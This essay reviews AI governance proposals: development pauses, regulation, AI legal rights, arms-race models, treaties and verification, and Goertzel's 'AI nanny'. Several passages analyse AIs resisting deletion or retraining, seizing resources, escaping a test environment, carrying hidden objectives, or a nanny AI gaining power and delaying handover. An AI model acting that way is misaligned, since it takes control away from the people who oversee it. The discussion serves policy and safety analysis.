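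Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models are an excellent source of evidence, so one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's argument for a late pause, except that Amodei believes the stage when a pause would be productive has already begun. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

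Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Instead, he proposes a speed limit that would make a company wait after training a much stronger model before using it to develop the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

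Such a wait would matter most in an intelligence explosion. If the next generation of AI took a year to develop and each later one took half as long as the one before, ten generations would take just under two years. A 90-day wait between generations would add more than two years, but a 14-day wait would add only about four months. The wait would have less effect if companies could keep improving AI quickly with their older models.

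Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem not to have minded, since Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day.

The AI Futures Project wants a far longer delay. Its proposal, described in Axios' *First look*, would postpone superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement under which the United States and China would verify each other's slowdown. Several companies in different countries would continue developing AI slowly and openly, sharing everything except the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, argues that society needs the time to prepare, but he accepts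 that governments may not listen.

If superintelligence could otherwise arrive in 2028, waiting until 2040 would be a 12-year delay. In Bostrom's timing model, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year and there is no discounting, that delay is best only if the starting risk is about 66 percent. A 3 percent discount rate lowers this to about 54 percent, and concern for future generations lowers it further. A person can therefore support the 2040 date without thinking disaster is almost certain, but someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent and cares only about people now alive would find the delay much too long.

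Opponents of the proposals distrust the companies' motives. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals. Audits could have that effect, but a waiting period that applied only to the most advanced models would mainly restrict the leading companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic.

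Others suspect that the companies do not intend to slow down. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and said Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Häggström had made a similar accusation before the September essay. The six-week delay is some evidence against these accusations, though six weeks is short for a company that says the next year could be so dangerous.

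Rivals pose a more practical problem than motives do. Amodei argues against a full pause because authoritarian states could get ahead, but they could also get ahead during a slowdown they don't join. A 90-day wait might use up only part of a country's lead. No country is likely to have a 12-year lead, so the 2040 plan depends on rivals keeping an agreement.

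## What did they propose that governments do at home?

A slowdown needs other countries to cooperate, but a government can act alone on its own companies, courts and research budget. Sotala and Yampolskiy separate measures that society could take from constraints that engineers could build into or around an AGI. They divide the societal measures into five groups: doing nothing, integrating AGI with society, regulating research, enhancing human abilities, and relinquishing the technology, as Joy wanted. They also say that a proposal must make nearly all AGIs safe or stop the rest from doing serious harm, which many proposals fail to do. Making only some AGIs safe is not enough if somebody else can build a dangerous one.

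### Doing nothing for now

The psychologist Steven Pinker and Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, were among those who opposed early action because they thought AGI was remote. Others expected AGI but thought it would develop slowly enough for governments to deal with it later.

This advice assumes that a government will notice when to act and can then act quickly. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that it could. They thought that countries might not regulate AGI until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone, and that full AGI might then arrive before they had finished negotiating.

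In 2015 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it was "much too early to think about regulation". Brundage and Bryson replied the next year that governments already had an AI policy, though it was largely unplanned. Governments paid for much of the research, made rules for driverless cars and drones, and influenced what companies built through patent, privacy and liability law. They also lacked expertise. When Toyota cars were reported to be accelerating on their own, the US Department of Transportation needed NASA's help to investigate the control systems.

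In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should postpone most rules but start building expertise, secure testing and flexible legal powers at once, because these take years to establish. As a warning against detailed early rules, they cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

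They would let governments spend almost without limit on this preparation because they think even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify the cost. That argument would support nearly any AI programme, and Martin and Pindyck's work on catastrophes shows why a country can't pay for every precaution that looks worthwhile on its own. The case for hiring experts early doesn't depend on that argument. Timing is a bigger problem. If AI can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, an agency that needs three years to recruit its staff will be late.

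### Fitting AGI into law and markets

Hanson compared the conflict between people and AGIs to the conflict between generations. The young often have different values from the old, but they leave retired people's savings alone because everyone benefits from laws that protect property. He wanted a legal system that both people and AGIs would have reason to uphold. The values of AGIs would matter less if voluntary exchange were the best way for them to get what they wanted.

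The roboticist Hans Moravec expected more efficient robots to squeeze people out of existence unless governments intervened. He thought taxation could support the human population for a long time. He also wanted laws requiring every AGI to be safe and subservient to human desires.

Moravec's tax would address part of the objection based on Clark's example of horses, whose work stopped earning enough to pay for their feed. People whose wages fell below the cost of living could live on the tax revenue. But they could collect it only as long as they controlled the government, and a law requiring AGIs to be subservient is of little use until somebody knows how to build AGIs that are.

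Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that trade would protect people for long. An AGI might gain from trading with people but gain more from eliminating them and trading with a better partner, much as people clear a forest to build houses. AGIs could also obey the law while selling people addictive products or spreading values that shifted power to the AGIs.

Any legal system would therefore need strong enforcement. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that even after a soft takeoff, AGIs would eventually become too powerful for people or narrow AI to police, so some of the police would have to be AGIs with the right values. A government able to build those would already have solved much of the safety problem. In a hard takeoff, there would be no time to integrate AGIs into a legal system. The researcher Anders Sandberg argued that legal and economic controls would be unreliable alone but would make a broader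 strategy more robust.

### Would legal rights for AI make people safer?

Hanson mainly wanted AGIs to respect human property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes also giving AGIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, as corporations already can. The proposal does not depend on whether AIs are conscious, because its purpose is to give them a reason to keep the peace.

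Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI's goals differ from the company's, the company has a reason to delete or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict with illustrative payoffs.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

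Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects deletion.

A right not to be deleted might not help either. People could still force the AI to work for them, and the AI would accept this only if it received more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. People would prefer this to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000. They can satisfy both conditions when there is 5,000 to divide, but not when there is 3,999.

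Contracts could work better because they create new value for both sides to share. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. Courts could enforce bargains of this size, but not a promise never to overthrow humanity, because no court would survive a breach.

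Salib and Goldstein write that contract rights for AIs could make cooperation "the dominant strategy", meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. By their own numbers it wouldn't be, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Mutual attack therefore remains a stable outcome. The rights add a peaceful one, but people and AIs would have to trust each other enough to reach it.

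They also leave out discounting, and suggest that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth over 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to less than 5,000. With one trade a day, peace could hold at a discount rate of up to about 20 percent a year. With one trade a month, the limit would be only 0.7 percent a year. A small chance that trading will stop has the same effect as discounting, so an AI that expected people to revoke its rights might still attack.

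Trade also requires people to have something to sell, which raises the comparison with horses again. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves. An AI that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason.

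An AI's incentive to cooperate with people depends on which resource it lacks. If it lacked chips, which people do not need to survive, it could gain by paying people to maintain its servers. If it lacked energy, it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Data centres need both chips and electricity, so nobody can assume that an AI would lack only chips. Giving AIs rights would still help Moravec's plan in one way, because a government can tax or fine an AI that owns something.

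### Review boards and agencies

Yampolskiy and his co-author Joshua Fox proposed review boards for AGI research, similar to the institutional review boards that must approve medical and social science research at universities. A board would decide whether a project was AGI research and could then supervise it, limit its funding, or ban all or part of it. It would also encourage work on safety.

Posner proposed a law requiring scientists in dangerous fields to submit their projects to a federal catastrophic risks assessment board, which would forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. The board would have to estimate that risk, and Posner's own analysis of the Brookhaven collider shows how easily such an estimate can reverse the decision.

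Both proposals assume that reviewers can recognise dangerous research before anyone does it, which Goertzel and Pitt doubted. A university board would also miss most frontier AI research today, because companies do it. A board with Posner's legal powers could also oversee companies, and its job would be easier than he might have expected, since only a few can afford the largest training runs.

The sociologist James Hughes preferred to regulate AGI as governments had regulated earlier technologies, through state agencies that cooperate internationally. Brundage and Bryson suggested an American AI and robotics commission, building on the legal scholar Ryan Calo's idea of a federal robotics commission. It would coordinate policy, gather expertise and plan for several possible futures. To compete with industry for staff, it could copy ARPA-E, an energy research agency that is allowed by law to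 hire quickly and pay competitive salaries.

An agency can correct its rules faster than a legislature can, but it is open to lobbying. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected established interests to push for faster or slower development, whichever was profitable. They also feared that developers who thought the danger exaggerated would follow only the letter of the rules, so a regulator would have to persuade engineers as well as politicians.

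### McGinnis's case for subsidy

McGinnis wanted the government to pay for safe AI instead of regulating AI research. He argued first that regulation would empower "the worst nations on earth". Computing was already essential to military power, and the American armed forces had gone from ten Predator drones in 2001 to 180 by the end of 2007. He thought that robots might do most of the fighting in wars 20 or 25 years later, and that no government would readily give up such an advantage. If the United States did, hostile states would have more incentive to develop the technology. He thought a treaty would not solve this problem because inspectors could not verify compliance.

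The argument relies on a favourable view of American power. McGinnis reasons that the United States gains more than other countries from world peace and prosperity, so it has more reason to maintain them. A reader in another country might accept that AI will matter in war without agreeing that everyone is safer when America leads.

His second argument was that a government could not control AI research even among its own residents. The research needed little money or equipment, and its results had profitable uses in more fields than those of nuclear research. He expected Joy's scientific oath to fail for similar reasons. Many scientists would refuse to take it, and others would break it for money or because their governments wanted weapons. Even honest scientists might break it by accident, since nobody could predict which discoveries would lead to strong AI.

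McGinnis proposed that governments subsidise friendly AI through grants like those of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. He thought officials knew too little to write requirements for a friendly AI, or even to define the finished product clearly enough to offer a prize for it. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that promised both to advance AI and to include suitable safeguards. The programme would start out "quite modest and inexpensive" and grow if it worked. If friendly AI kept a lead in computing power, it could help people find ways to prevent the dangers of other AI.

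The argument about other countries is much stronger against a ban than against rules that are easy to follow. A law that halted American companies' work for five years could end their lead, but complying with a law that made them publish a safety plan might take a few weeks of staff time. McGinnis treats the military case against prohibition as a case against regulation in general. His argument about individuals is much weaker now that the best systems need enormous data centres.

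McGinnis's proposed subsidy for friendly AI also has weaknesses. Grants influence only the people who apply for them, so a company with its own money could ignore the grant panels and their safeguards. Friendly AI would then have to be powerful enough to protect everyone from the company's system, but a modest programme could not keep a lead in computing power over companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The government would also find it hard to know when to expand the programme, because McGinnis would have it wait for evidence of progress towards a goal that he says it cannot clearly define.

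Other proposals for public funding avoid some of these problems. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested an organisation that would act like a venture capitalist, backing promising teams and dropping those that made no significant progress on safe AGI. Brundage and Bryson wanted public agencies to fund research on safety, ethics and policy directly. They noted that the Human Genome Project had a separate programme on ethics and law, which was widely thought to have affected neither policy nor the science. They therefore proposed building safety work into technical projects wherever possible, so that a system's designers would also have to think about its dangers.

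### Computer security and income support

The Foresight workshop produced more specific ideas on computer security. Duettmann describes a plan for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, which collects software flaws. The NSA would privately tell the makers and users of each product about its flaws, then publish any that remained unfixed after a deadline. Companies would have a strong reason to repair their products in time, but those that missed the deadline would be exposed to any criminal who read the list. The NSA would also lose many of its own spying methods.

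Duettmann also suggests paying hackers to report flaws and holding contests that reward defence, because an earlier government contest had tended to encourage attack. Secure software was already possible. One operating system kernel, seL4, had a mathematical proof of its security and had withstood a full-scale test attack.

The report also explains that few companies used such methods because a company could succeed with insecure software. Cryptocurrency systems were under more pressure to be secure, because thieves attacked them constantly and nobody refunded the losses. This suggests that making companies pay for the damage their insecure products cause might achieve more than another research programme. One objection at the workshop was that weak security might be worth keeping, because a country could then sabotage a rival's AGI project without bombing it. Others thought such sabotage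 could be destabilising too, and the group did not reach agreement.

The workshop's proposals for preventing unrest over lost income and status included a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), "universal basic outcome", "universal basic provision" and an "Inheritance Day" on which people would receive shares of unclaimed resources. Duettmann gives no amounts and does not say who would pay.

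Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of US output. The federal government raises most of its revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls. If AGI replaced a large share of workers, some of that revenue would disappear just as more people needed the payments. To fund a basic income, the government would then need something like Moravec's tax on the machines' owners, and it would have to introduce the tax before those owners became powerful enough to refuse.

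The workshop's general advice to governments was to investigate near-term threats, including technological unemployment, to encourage cooperation between organisations, and to give more money to AI safety groups. More than half of the participants worked at institutes that study AI risk, so the funding recommendation was partly in their own interest.

### What the survey's authors preferred

Sotala and Yampolskiy broadly agree with those who see funding for safe AGI as "the primary solution", because integration can't work without safe AGIs, whereas a safe design might lead to a good outcome even after a hard takeoff. Unlike McGinnis, they support regulation too, though they are unsure what form it should take. Countries have regulated many other technologies, and Sotala and Yampolskiy consider an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. Regulation also complements funding, since only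 rules can make a reluctant company use a safe design that grants have produced.

They also saw some promise in enhancing people, mainly through uploading, which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer. An uploaded research team could think much faster than other people and might do years of safety work in months. The team would be very powerful, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy.

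Yudkowsky thought uploading was likely to come too late. He compared it to enlarging a living bird until it could carry passengers, when it would be easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747. So far he has been right about the order, since AI systems are close to general intelligence and nobody has uploaded a human mind.

### What became law

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI, and asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do. In the resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a policy of "trust but verify", with more transparency from developers, outside assessments, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They took no position on any particular bill.

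California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains several of these measures, though they may not have come from the report. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the California law and the New York and Illinois laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The table compares these laws with the early proposals.

| Law | Main requirements | Closest early idea | Main difference |
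|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | Posner's advice to gather information first | Developers must disclose the information by law |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | The same | Faster reports, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
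| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Yampolskiy and Fox's review boards | Auditors examine companies, not proposals for research |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment for the most capable general-purpose models | Hughes's regulatory agencies | One set of rules covers 27 countries |

The early review boards would have decided whether a project could go ahead. The California and New York laws do much less. They leave each company to write its own safety framework and let the public see what it promised, which helps if journalists, customers or prosecutors act on the information.

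New York's law applies to large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for any company it covers. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, whatever the deadline, and OpenAI took months to discover some of its June incidents.

Outside audits could help with both problems. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that lawmakers in both New York and Illinois were considering them. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the Illinois law is the first state law to require them, so New York evidently left them out. The first audits come a year after the law takes effect, which gives auditors time to learn the work, but a year is a long time given how fast AI has been advancing.

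Europe's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks. Winter and Bullock note that the code of practice under the Act has transparency and reporting requirements similar to those in the American state laws. The code also invokes a version of the precautionary principle that weighs the cost of regulating against the cost of failing to regulate, which is close to Posner's approach.

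The European law suggests a partial answer to McGinnis. It applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the European Union, so lawmakers in a large market can regulate companies based elsewhere. But a company can still decide not to sell there, and the law exempts military systems, which were McGinnis's greatest worry.

### The federal bills of late 2026

In April 2026, Winter and Bullock argued that an international ban on frontier development or a moratorium on data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That is still true, but members of Congress have begun to propose stronger measures than disclosure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of AI models and allow the government to block dangerous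 ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act comes closest to the commission that Brundage and Bryson wanted. It would give the government a permanent body of experts but set no binding federal safety standards. The main difference from their plan is that the act includes the power to block a model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it more like Posner's board than any of the state laws are. But Posner's board would have reviewed the research before it began. Companies train and test models before they release them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a testing environment, so approval at release would have come too late to stop them.

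The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to watch development as it happens. This resembles the supervision Yampolskiy and Fox had in mind. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. Hanson also wanted to control AGI through law and property, but his laws would have applied to the AGIs rather than their makers. Applying the law to makers is more practical as long as a company can still control its models and can pay for the damage.

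Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators would arrive in the middle of 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers before then.

McGinnis's objection about other countries applies more to these proposals than to the state laws. A regulator that held back an American model for a year would give foreign developers a year to catch up, unless their governments did the same.

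## What did they propose to prevent a race between states?

A government that holds back its companies falls behind if other governments don't do the same. Each country may therefore let its developers move faster than it would like because it expects the others to do so. Several early writers tried to work out how dangerous this competition would be and what might stop it.

### A model of the race

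*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the problem with a simple mathematical model in which the competing teams can be companies or countries. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

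A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ*, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is high, a team gains little by neglecting safety.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *μ* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same safety level, *s*, each wins half the time. If one of them then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth *s*, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by one percentage point, which is a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss as long as *s* is above 0.5, so both teams cut their safety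 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With *n* teams, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

Each of the two teams ends up with a 25 percent chance of succeeding. If both kept an agreement to take full precautions, each would have a 50 percent chance, but each would be tempted to break it. A team that secretly lowered its safety to 0.82 while its rival stayed at 1 would win two-thirds of the time and raise its chance of success to 54 percent, while its rival's chance would fall to 34 percent.

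The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* at 1.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostility between teams always increases the risk. Adding teams usually does too, because a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by cutting back on safety. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

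The most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With two hostile teams and *μ* at 2, there is no risk if nobody knows anyone's capability, a 33 percent risk if each team knows its own, and a 42 percent risk if everyone knows everything. But in the table, two moderately hostile teams are safer if they know both capabilities than if each knows only its own. Complete ignorance is also no longer possible, since AI companies publish test results and can try one another's products.

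In the model, teams choose their safety levels without being able to negotiate, which may be why some later work reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The race stops if the risk is high and continues indefinitely if it is low. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain, because a firm that can't see how far its rival has got has less reason to trust a promise to go slowly.

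*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence of how people behave in such a race. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. Weaker teams also take more risk in the version of the model where teams know only their own capability. But no player was risking a real catastrophe, so real governments might be more careful.

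### What should competitors share?

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would give its rival a reason to cut corners and overtake it, and any less would sacrifice safety for no benefit. If *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. That chance rises to 80 percent if the leader publishes its code and the rival closes half the gap.

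In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) distinguishes between kinds of openness. Sharing safety methods and goals openly is plausibly good for both present and future people. Sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could make the race closer, until the winner could not use any safety method that caused a delay or limited performance without falling behind.

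Bostrom expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, he thinks its value may depend on whether one prioritizes the present generation or weighs all future generations equally. People who hope AI will cure them have more reason to accept a closer race if openness brings the cure sooner.

The Foresight workshop leaned towards openness. Duettmann reports that a more open publishing culture would be helpful, particularly in Chinese companies, and suggests that researchers could make openness a condition of taking a job. Openness might build trust between countries, but it would also help developers in each country catch up with those in others. Sharing only safety research would partly avoid this problem, although some safety methods also make AI more capable.

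### Might the losing country strike first?

Sotala and Yampolskiy report James Miller's suggestion that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike, even if it expected retaliation to kill most of its people, because it thought reaching AGI first was worth those deaths. The mere possibility that a rival was close to AGI might be enough to start the war.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained why a country might be so afraid of coming second. They did not expect AI-controlled drones to upset the balance of power, because a country with slightly older weapons can still deter an attack. But in an intelligence explosion, a rival only months behind could have technology many generations older, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely, nuclear weapons included. The United States had a four-year lead over the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, and a lead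 of that length in AI might make a monopoly permanent.

In the race model, a country would need an enmity well above 1 to start such a war, because it would have to prefer its own near-destruction to the other side's success. Armstrong and colleagues left such cases out. Few governments have hated a rival that much, though a government that expected the winner to destroy it anyway might reason the same way. The government would also have to know when to strike, since an early strike might start a nuclear war over a project that was going to fail, and by the time the evidence was clear it might be too late.

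A country would be more likely to attack a rival's data centres than to launch a nuclear strike, because data centres are large and hard to hide. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed basing deterrence on this threat, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A country would have less reason to try to dominate others with AI if it expected its rivals to sabotage the project. This requires no treaty, but countries would need to agree roughly on what counts as an attempt at dominance. Otherwise one side might bomb what the other considered an ordinary commercial data centre.

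### Would a treaty be worth more than nuclear arms control?

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, looked at how general AI differs from nuclear weapons as a subject for arms control. Shulman and Armstrong later argued that countries have more to gain from an AI agreement than from a nuclear one. One more nuclear power doesn't threaten everyone with immediate destruction, since deterrence still works. But an AI that could start an intelligence explosion would endanger every country, either through an accident or by giving whoever controlled it military dominance.

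Some analysts doubt that racing serves a country's interests, even without a treaty. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They object that this overestimates the gains from racing and overlooks that racing increases the dangers and makes the opponent more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would leave less time for alignment research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. It warns that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

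Wilson (2013) made the most detailed early proposal for a treaty, in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*. The treaty would cover AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology. An international body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public would decide whether there were reasonable grounds for concern about a line of research. If so, countries would have to regulate the research or even temporarily prohibit it, and its supporters would have to answer the concern before it could go ahead.

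The treaty would also require dangerous laboratories to register and open their records to inspectors. Researchers would join professional bodies, like lawyers' bar associations, and would have to report colleagues who broke the rules. Reviewers could require scientists to remove dangerous details from a publication. Even if nobody could estimate the chance of a disaster, the experts could demand cheap precautions against the worst case, such as a reliable way to stop any superintelligent AI connected to weapons.

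This design lets governments sign before they agree on how dangerous AGI is. But it leaves that disagreement to the experts, who would have to say what level of concern was reasonable. Wilson would let a majority or two-thirds of member countries overrule the experts, and suggests the treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer as a model for binding changes to the rules. Industry could develop substitutes for those substances, but there may be no substitute for the military advantage of AGI. The United States and China would be reluctant to join a treaty that let smaller countries outvote them on AGI.

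### How inspectors could catch a cheat

In the two-team example, secret cheating raised a team's chance of success by only about four percentage points. If inspectors caught cheats half the time, a penalty equal to a tenth of the value of success would deter them. Shulman and Armstrong's main worry is that nobody could punish a cheat who won. If penalties fell only on cheats who lost, they would have to exceed a quarter of the value of success, and a country that expected to win might cheat despite any penalty it was likely to face.

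Inspectors would therefore have to find violations before the race was over. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, includes detection "soon enough to be useful" in its test for AI verification. Visiting each site once a year would be much too rare, because a violation that began at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average, and the leading companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

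*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* explains that countries declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors then measure it and watch the declared sites. Inspectors rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. Countries could declare AI chips and data centres in the same way.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ten methods for detecting unauthorised AI development and unauthorised data centres. Some, such as satellite images, need no permission from the other country. Others require that country to admit inspectors, and a third kind relies on the hardware itself. A treaty would probably need all three kinds, because satellites can't show what a data centre is computing.

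One Cold War example shows how much access rivals will sometimes accept. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe thirty American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. For thirteen years, Americans watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned missile. Inspecting a data centre would be harder in one respect. Inspectors would have to examine what its chips were doing, because a finished AI model can leave through a network cable, while a missile has to leave through a gate.

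That much access could expose secrets. CNAS (2022), an American security think tank, points out that openness that reassures a rival may also reveal weaknesses in a country's own forces. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) say that the strength of verification depends partly on how much inspectors can see, whether they are independent, and whether visits are automatic or need a request. The strongest arrangements will be the hardest for a country to accept because they let outsiders see the most.

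Shulman suggested using AI inspectors to solve this problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that such a system could have unlimited access to a country's secrets but report only treaty violations. Early AI could also help people search surveillance data for secret projects. But both sides would have to trust the inspector. A country might fear that its rival had hidden a second set of instructions in the software, and researchers have already trained simple hidden objectives into AI systems. The inspector would also have to be good at recognising dangerous research, which people still struggle to define.

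### Watching everyone

If anyone could build AGI with ordinary computers, inspecting data centres would not be enough. Governments would need to watch researchers and computers everywhere. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect strong political resistance to such surveillance and doubt that people would accept it just to reduce the risk from AGI. But surveillance is growing for other reasons, and they suggest that governments might use it to police AGI too.

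Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a warning from Mark Walker that people would sabotage a surveillance system that invaded their privacy too much. Walker wanted cameras that automatically removed private details but kept evidence of danger, such as pictures of bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy think this can't be done effectively, because researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data. Others, including the writer David Brin, wanted citizens to be able to watch the authorities in return. That might expose some abuses, but a citizen with a camera would have little power over a government that could read everyone's messages.

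Ben Goertzel went further and proposed putting a machine in charge. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) describes an AGI connected to surveillance systems worldwide and in control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its work while they decided what kind of superintelligence they wanted. It would also help to end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods. It would hand control to a more intelligent AI after at most 200 years, a limit Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considers an AI nanny that would block superintelligence forever.

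Goertzel argues for the nanny partly because he believes that people can't stop technology from advancing, and that small groups will be able to do more and more damage as it does. He also thinks the nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably produced a good future, because the nanny would not have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it.

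These safeguards may not be enough. Goertzel describes the nanny as only mildly superhuman, but also says it might be as far above people as people are above apes, and apes cannot overrule people. Its goals would also have to be right from the start, since it would resist changing them. Goertzel would instruct it to consider that it might have misunderstood its goals, but he admits that it could misunderstand that instruction too. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's argument that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a safe superintelligence.

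Goertzel dismisses the concern that the nanny would seek power for itself. He thinks Omohundro's argument about resource-seeking applies only to AIs that compete with others of similar strength. But extra resources can be useful to an AI even if it has no rivals. A nanny instructed to guard the world for 200 years would have a reason to gain more control over it, and perhaps to delay handing over power if it doubted its successor.

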